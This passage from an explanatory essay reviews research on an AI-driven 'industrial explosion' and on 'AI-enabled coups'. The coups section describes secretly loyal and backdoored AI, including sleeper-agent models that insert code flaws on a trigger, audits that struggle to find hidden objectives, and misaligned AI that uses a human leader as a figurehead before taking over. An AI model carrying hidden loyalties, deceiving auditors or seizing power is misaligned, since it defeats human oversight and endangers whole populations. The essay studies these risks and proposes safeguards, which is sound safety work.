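In the first stage, workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI can watch them and give advice. The best workers in a firm produce up to twice as much as the average worker, and the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that AI could bring everyone up to those levels, and that office workers moving to manual jobs could double the workforce. Multiplying the three gains gives 12, which they round to 10.

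After *The industrial explosion* was posted on LessWrong, one commenter replied that metal and chemical plants already run day and night, so better-directed workers would add little there. They thought a tenfold rise was feasible only if industry switched to more valuable products, such as robots. Another commenter noted that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, which makes doubling their number difficult. One author conceded that the estimate may still be too low for poor countries, since workers there have more room to improve.

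The robot stage matters more because that is when production starts to feed back into itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time from US manufacturing. Manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would take about two years to produce equipment worth as much as their own. Better management by AI might make the factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

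The other calculation starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does the same job as a labourer paid $40,000 a year, but works three times the hours at twice the average pace. Its work is therefore worth $240,000 a year, and it pays for itself in five months. The added cost of building new factories, and of building them quickly, lengthens the payback time to between one and two years. Cheaper labour then shortens it to about one year.

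Neither figure is firm. The note's main text concludes that the doubling time is about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". Both calculations also assume that owners reinvest everything they produce. One author acknowledged on LessWrong that people now consume about 80% of output, and that doublings would take five times as long if that continued.

To estimate the acceleration, Davidson and Hadshar look at how costs in other industries fall as production grows. They expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. Output grows a thousandfold in less than five and a half years, instead of the ten it would take at a constant growth rate. Some of the underlying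 figures, including the one for the whole economy, track research spending instead of units produced. Those figures apply to robots only if robot research doubles whenever the robot population does.

Nanotechnology comes last because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar first called days or weeks an upper bound on how fast robots could double in number. After a commenter asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, one of them withdrew the phrase "upper bound" and added that the limit could also be slower, because fruit flies may be too simple to rebuild an economy.

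They also extrapolated the cost trends to the largest robot population the Earth could power. If robots were as efficient as human bodies, 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 100 trillion of them, about a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far. At that population, the median trend implies a doubling time of a few hours. The most optimistic trend implies less than a second, which is absurd and suggests that such trends cannot hold over such a long range.

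One commenter gave a physical reason to doubt the comparison with living things. Most organisms grow quickly because they eat compounds that other organisms have already made, using around 1 megajoule of energy per kilogram. Industry has to start from rock, which takes around 100 megajoules per kilogram. A co-author pointed to duckweed, a plant that lives on sunlight and doubles in a few days. The commenter answered that duckweed takes its materials from air and water, where they are already separate. Biology is therefore a poor guide to how fast machines made of metal and silicon could multiply.

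### Why it would start later

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion, because AI research is easier to automate than physical work. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks, happens entirely on computers, and leaves plenty of records for AI to learn from, whereas data about physical tasks is expensive to collect.

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to be slower at first than an intelligence explosion because physical copies take time to build. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies almost at once, while a company with a perfect robot design would need years to build millions of robots. Building a factory also takes longer than training an AI.

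Their other argument for slower growth compares rates of improvement. They estimated that robots double in cost-efficiency every one to four years, compared with about two years for AI chips and a year or less for algorithms. A commenter argued that the doubling time for chips since 2008 seems closer to four or five years, and one author agreed. That leaves only the comparison with algorithms to support the argument.

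The delay could be short if the machines already exist. Another commenter observed that there are many cars and drones that better AI could control. There might also be many general-purpose robots by the time AI can operate them well.

### Mines, energy and permits

Commenters on LessWrong also argued about raw materials. A critic wrote that a new mine typically needs more than a decade of exploration and feasibility work, 1.8 years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction. A co-author replied that a three-year construction time does not limit the economy to doubling every three years, because robots could start many mines at once.

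The reply works for construction. If output doubles yearly, it grows eightfold in three years, so companies would need seven new mines under way for every one in operation. Over the full 14 years, the ratio would be more than 16,000 to one. The robot economy could start with known deposits that are too poor to mine profitably today, but it would eventually need much faster exploration and permitting as well.

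Davidson and Hadshar also argue from history that shortages have never stopped economic growth, because people found new deposits, substitutes and more efficient methods. Assessing the strength of this evidence, a commenter noted that the economy has grown by four or five orders of magnitude in the past 10,000 years. It would therefore be surprising if resources ran short during the next tenfold growth, but not very surprising if they did during the next thousandfold growth. At one doubling a year, the economy would grow a thousandfold in ten years.

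Energy may limit growth sooner. Another commenter cited studies finding that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate as much energy as it took to make, so a solar-powered factory would struggle to copy itself in a year. The reply was that better technology could shorten this payback time enormously. That supports the case for fast growth later on, but the initial estimate of one year assumes present-day technology. Fossil fuels could cover part of the energy shortfall.

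In the long run, heat limits industrial growth on Earth. Davidson and Hadshar think energy use could rise between 1,000- and 10,000-fold before the planet became too hot to live on. If energy use grew in step with output, output could double only 10 to 13 times before industry had to use less energy per unit of output or move into space.

Governments might stop the process long before then. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, reviews nine arguments against explosive growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It lists the strength of regulation and physical bottlenecks among the main open questions. Shulman answers in the 80,000 Hours interview that places such as China and Dubai already build very quickly, and that others will permit more construction when it is more profitable.

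### What production data imply

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a more detailed estimate than Davidson and Hadshar, who used a single ratio for all of manufacturing. Binder used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns. The estimate applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests its output. With robots and computer chips in place of workers, the economy could double roughly every year.

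This method accounts for supply chains, since the economy has to make its own steel, machine tools and electricity in the right proportions. Binder found that the result changes little even if robots and chips cost ten times as much. Several other changes slow growth without stopping it:

- With construction delays included, doubling takes well under two years.
- If the economy reinvests only half of its output, doubling takes 20 months.
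- If it gives up fossil fuels at today's production costs, doubling takes close to two years.

These rates describe an economy that is already automated. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double from today's economy, which has few robots and a shortage of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

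Although the estimate applies data from 2017 to a very different economy, Binder considers it conservative because factories designed for robots would be more efficient than factories designed for people. He also argues that raw materials matter little, since mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing growth greatly. That reasoning is sound if more spending quickly produces more ore. However, the critic on LessWrong was concerned about how long mines take to develop as well as what they cost, and Binder's argument addresses only the cost.

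Binder's replies to two other objections are stronger. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before there were too few workers. Slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years but not prevent it.

Binder argues that a ban in one country would send the robots to another, which would soon be far richer. But the second country would still need advanced chips, and Forethought lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands among the countries in that supply chain. A few governments acting together might be able to slow the build-out considerably, at least until someone built a rival supply chain.

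### Uptake in a small circle

Binder's result agrees closely with Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar had thanked Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting that they compare factory output with factory capital. Binder is also a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving, Davidson's former employer, although his article does not mention Davidson. In Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Forethought had already interviewed Binder about the work. The person who reposted that interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is.

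*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article by Benjamin Todd for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is clearer evidence of Davidson's influence. Todd has a section on the industrial explosion and cites Davidson and Hadshar for the figure of 100 trillion robots. He takes the speed of growth from Erdil and Besiroglu, whose model gives about 30% a year if a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000. At that rate output doubles every 2.6 years, or faster if the robots also contribute to innovation.

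In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (January 2026), Davidson and MacAskill discussed why the industrial explosion gets about 1% as much attention as the intelligence explosion. One possible reason is that Davidson's sequence puts superhuman AI first, so people who expect that order may see robot factories as a later problem. The two also considered whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. If the physical stage takes years and gives the advantage to whoever builds fastest, a lead in AI software might not determine which country ends up strongest.

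## AI-enabled coups: a small group seizing power with AI

If AI made one country far stronger than the rest, it would matter a great deal who controlled that country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, might seize power in an AI-enabled coup, using advanced AI in place of the human supporters that a coup used to need. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely to attempt one, and warn that it could happen even in an established democracy.

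The term also covers some cases in which people still do the fighting. In one of the paper's scenarios, most of an army takes advice from the same AI system. The plotters hack the system and use it to tell everyone at once that the army already supports the coup.

### Why coups have needed people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, few of them in mature democracies. Some needed very few soldiers. Sixty deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson explains how such small groups can succeed, using a theory from the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that the army supports them. If nobody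 contradicts the announcement, other soldiers expect the coup to succeed and join it.

A coup therefore needs a small force and many people who stand aside and then keep working for the new rulers. Any of them can refuse. Officials can resign or leak, workers can strike, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal too, so a plotter could hardly suggest a coup to them.

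Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove a check on coups by doing the work of people who could otherwise refuse to take part. Their argument depends most on AI surpassing top experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and controlling robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. They write that the AI of early 2025 was far from this. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an AI that used computation as efficiently as the human brain. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leader who secretly diverted 1% of a company's computing power might have the equivalent of a million capable people plotting for him.

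The argument applies whether or not developers solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. If they solve it, they can align AI to one person, and if they fail without noticing, a leader might still stage a coup with AI that later takes power for itself. The paper does not estimate how many leaders would want to attempt a coup.

### Three risk factors

*Singular loyalty* means an institution's AI workforce openly obeys its leader. A president might argue that military robots should follow the commander-in-chief, as drones do now, and push the policy through during a confrontation with China. People would object that this would make a coup possible, but a president with enough support could override them.

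*Secret loyalty* means that an AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it but secretly works for someone else. A backdoor makes a system misbehave in response to a few preset inputs, whereas a secretly loyal system would pursue its master's interests flexibly, in situations nobody had planned for. Researchers at Anthropic have trained "sleeper agents", including a model that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Davidson called this a loose analogue, and thought that testers could probably detect any secret loyalty in 2025 models. He worries about later systems, which might build their own successors with few people watching. A loyalty could then pass from one generation to the next and reach military systems years after it began.

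*Exclusive access* means a few people can use much more powerful AI than anyone else. A software intelligence explosion could give one company such a lead, and rising costs or a government takeover could leave only one project at the frontier. Its leaders might then keep the best systems to themselves for security reasons. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had not released it when the paper appeared in April 2025. If AI were improving many times faster, a delay of a few months would leave outsiders far behind.

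A president can demand open loyalty but would have to intervene in AI development to gain exclusive access. A company head has that access by default but would have to hide any loyalty built into systems sold to the government.

### What counts as an AI-enabled coup

| Event | Who ends up in power | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | A person or small group | AI that replaces supporters or outmatches opponents |
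| AI takeover | The AI itself | AI with aims that its developers did not intend |
| Ordinary military coup | Officers or other elites | Soldiers who join in or stand aside |
| Democratic backsliding | An elected leader | Supporters who help remove checks on the leader's power |

The categories of human takeover and AI takeover overlap. A coup leader might believe he is in charge while the AI is only using him until it no longer needs a human figurehead. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson's Alignment Forum post about the paper, asked whether that would count as a human takeover or an AI takeover, and treated the question as a matter of definition. Over a long enough period, "AI takeover" seems the better description.

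When an elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks on his power by legal steps, this is backsliding, at least at first. Davidson and colleagues say backsliding can end in an "executive coup", in which the head of state removes the last effective limits on his power, though there may be no clear moment when this happens. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years that became an authoritarian state over the two decades after Hugo Chávez took office. AI could help such a leader win elections, find loopholes and replace reluctant officials.

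Davidson doubts that the fully legal route could be quick in the United States, because amending the Constitution takes large majorities in Congress and among the states, and senators serve six-year terms. He expects an impatient leader either to set up a rival legislature of doubtful legality, as Venezuela's government did, or to automate the army carelessly and then use it. Using the army this way would clearly be an AI-enabled coup. If every step stayed legal, the term would apply only once the leader had escaped all effective control, and reasonable people could disagree about when that happened.

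A company could also become more powerful than the state without breaking a law. If industrial growth let it expand faster than the rest of the country for long enough, it might buy most of the country's resources and effectively become the government. Davidson and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote but leave it out of their analysis. The takeover would become a coup if, say, the government tried to break up the company and the chief executive ordered the company's robots to build weapons. Excluding the legal route fits the word "coup", which describes how someone takes power, but citizens might end up equally powerless either way.

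### Proposed safeguards

The paper recommends rules on what AI may be used for. Developers would put some of them in a model specification, a document that describes how an AI system should behave and guides its training. Under these rules, AI should follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or get around a company's security. Government AI should not serve a party's interests, and no single official should command enough military AI to stage a coup.

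Since a model could pretend to follow such rules, the paper also calls for audits. It cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Outside auditors therefore need much deeper access than ordinary customers have. They also need AI of comparable quality, which is a problem if one company is far ahead.

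Sharing access is meant to prevent such a gap. Davidson and colleagues would make most strategic and general-purpose abilities public. Where that is too dangerous, they would give access to employees, auditors and legislators from all major parties. They would keep military research closed but have several government bodies oversee it.

Governments should also buy military AI from several independent suppliers. This works only if the suppliers do not all build on the same company's models. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggested letting one company's AI control a robot and another company's AI shut it down. A single national AI project would make such cross-checking much harder, so the paper advises against one unless it is needed to reduce other risks. Davidson added that a carefully designed national project could be safer than the situation in 2025, when there were few rules.

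Some of the rules would obstruct legitimate work. Researchers who study hidden loyalties have to create models with them, so an AI that always refused to help would block research on detection. The paper suggests allowing such work if several people approve it, or logging it for later review.

A determined leader could abolish many of these safeguards. The authors reply that some, such as contract terms, can be changed only if both parties agree, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. That is a good reason to act early, but the safeguards offer little protection against someone who has already decided to stage a coup and has the political support to remove them.

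### AI that is loyal to the law

Making AI loyal to the law instead of a leader is an imperfect solution. Filan pointed out in the AXRP interview that the law is often unclear, and that breaking it has sometimes done good. The United States, for example, exists because colonies illegally broke away from Britain. An army of machines that enforced existing law perfectly might have prevented that, and could keep an unjust government in power today.

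Davidson conceded that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much, but said that nobody can avoid the choice. If California declared independence, human soldiers and officials would decide what to do at the time, whereas an automated army would act on dispositions somebody had given it years before, whether or not that person had thought about secession.

The paper's appendix considers several ways for AI to interpret unclear rules and finds a danger in each. Following the rule-writers' intentions would give them too much power. Deferring to a committee or court would let its members stage a coup. An AI that relied on its own reading might accept a loophole that no human officer would take seriously. Davidson suggested to Filan that AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. He also told 80,000 Hours that a very broad group of people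 should be able to override the rules, much as large majorities can amend a constitution.

Davidson was not confident that the text of the US Constitution forbids a robot army that obeys only the president. If it does not, AI that follows the letter of the law could allow the command structure he fears. Legislators would have to decide who commands such an army before anyone built it.

### Would it work?

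Militaries may never automate that far, or may do so only with strong protections. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, noted that the danger is obvious and that Congress has a large say in what the military buys. Davidson expects people to raise the alarm, but thinks competition between countries will push armies to automate anyway. A coup would not need a fully automated army either. It could succeed if 10% of the forces were loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a crisis.

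This reply is more convincing about seizing power than about keeping it. Davidson accepts that if only the army were automated, a coup in the United States would cause uproar and bring the country to a halt. Robots that would fire on protesters would weaken the resistance, but the new rulers would still need people to run the economy until AI could do it. He also told AXRP that "robot soldiers" are a simplification. A real automated force would contain hundreds of different systems, and a company might find it very hard to keep secret control of them all.

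Rival AI developers offer some protection against coups. Two companies with similar abilities can audit each other's models, and a secret loyalty in one company's models gives little reason to expect one in the other's. Davidson thinks two independent developers would provide much of this protection. But rivalry does less to stop a president, who might pressure every company at once. Even if the president's opponents had equally good AI, they could not install it in robots that the government owns.

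Safeguards could also help people who would misuse them. A commenter on the Alignment Forum raised, without endorsing it, the cynical possibility that leaders would respond to the risk by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies, so that their side would win if a coup came. The paper's requirement that rival parties, courts and outside auditors be included partly addresses this concern, but it would not help if a government adopted the language of coup prevention and kept the supervision to itself.

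### How it compares with AI takeover

In a forum post, Davidson called the risk "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". On AXRP he ranked it second to AI takeover in importance, but thought extra work on coups would do more good because so few people were working on them. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, which he called "very made up", and gave roughly the same number for AI takeover. He explained the estimate by imagining two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, which multiply to 16%, and then wondered whether the total should be higher because a president and a company offer separate routes to a coup.

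Davidson wrote in the post that even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, its neglect would make it worth working on. A commenter replied that this assumption could instead favor a coup. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. A coup would then be the better outcome if it ended the race to build AI and so prevented an AI takeover that was more than 10% likely.

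A reply in the thread challenged the assumption that a coup would do much to prevent AI takeover. Someone who stages a coup with AI gives the AI an excellent chance to seize power. If the AI hands power back to the leader instead, alignment was probably going well, and AI takeover was unlikely anyway. The coup would then mostly have replaced a future in which nobody took over. The commenter answered that misaligned AI might go on using the leader for a while, and that the international race could continue. The reply weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it, so each safeguard needs checking for its effect on both risks. Audits for hidden aims help with both, while concentrating AI in one national project might reduce one and increase the other.

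### From coups to concentrations of power

The concern predates the paper. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that Carl Shulman had been discussing it for several years, and that Finnveden deserved credit for "anything sensible" Davidson said about it. Researchers in a related field had already studied how AI could strengthen authoritarian governments, though mostly without focusing on sudden seizures of power.

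Podcasts spread the term further. Davidson discussed it in the Future of Life Institute's episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025), which The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. In 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* applied the term to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly. The post argues that Mythos reduces the number of people a group would need to cause targeted disruption. This claim is more modest than the paper's, since the plotters would still need human allies.

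In a 2026 paper on automated AI research, Chan and colleagues, including Davidson himself, cite *AI-Enabled Coups* on the loss of checks on power. Anthropic made a very similar argument in Claude's constitution, a January 2026 document setting out the model's intended values. There, Anthropic argues that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people to cooperate, and asks Claude to refuse to be one of those "many hands", even if the request comes from Anthropic. The resemblance alone does not show that Anthropic took the argument from Davidson and colleagues.

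The constitution uses the term "concentrations of power", which also covers a company that outgrows the state. Davidson finds "coup" unhelpful in many settings because it sounds extreme and seems to accuse particular people. He suggests talking about checks and balances or the rule of law instead. He also suggests replacing "preventing secret loyalties" with "system integrity", which means that an AI system does what its makers say it does and nobody has tampered with it.
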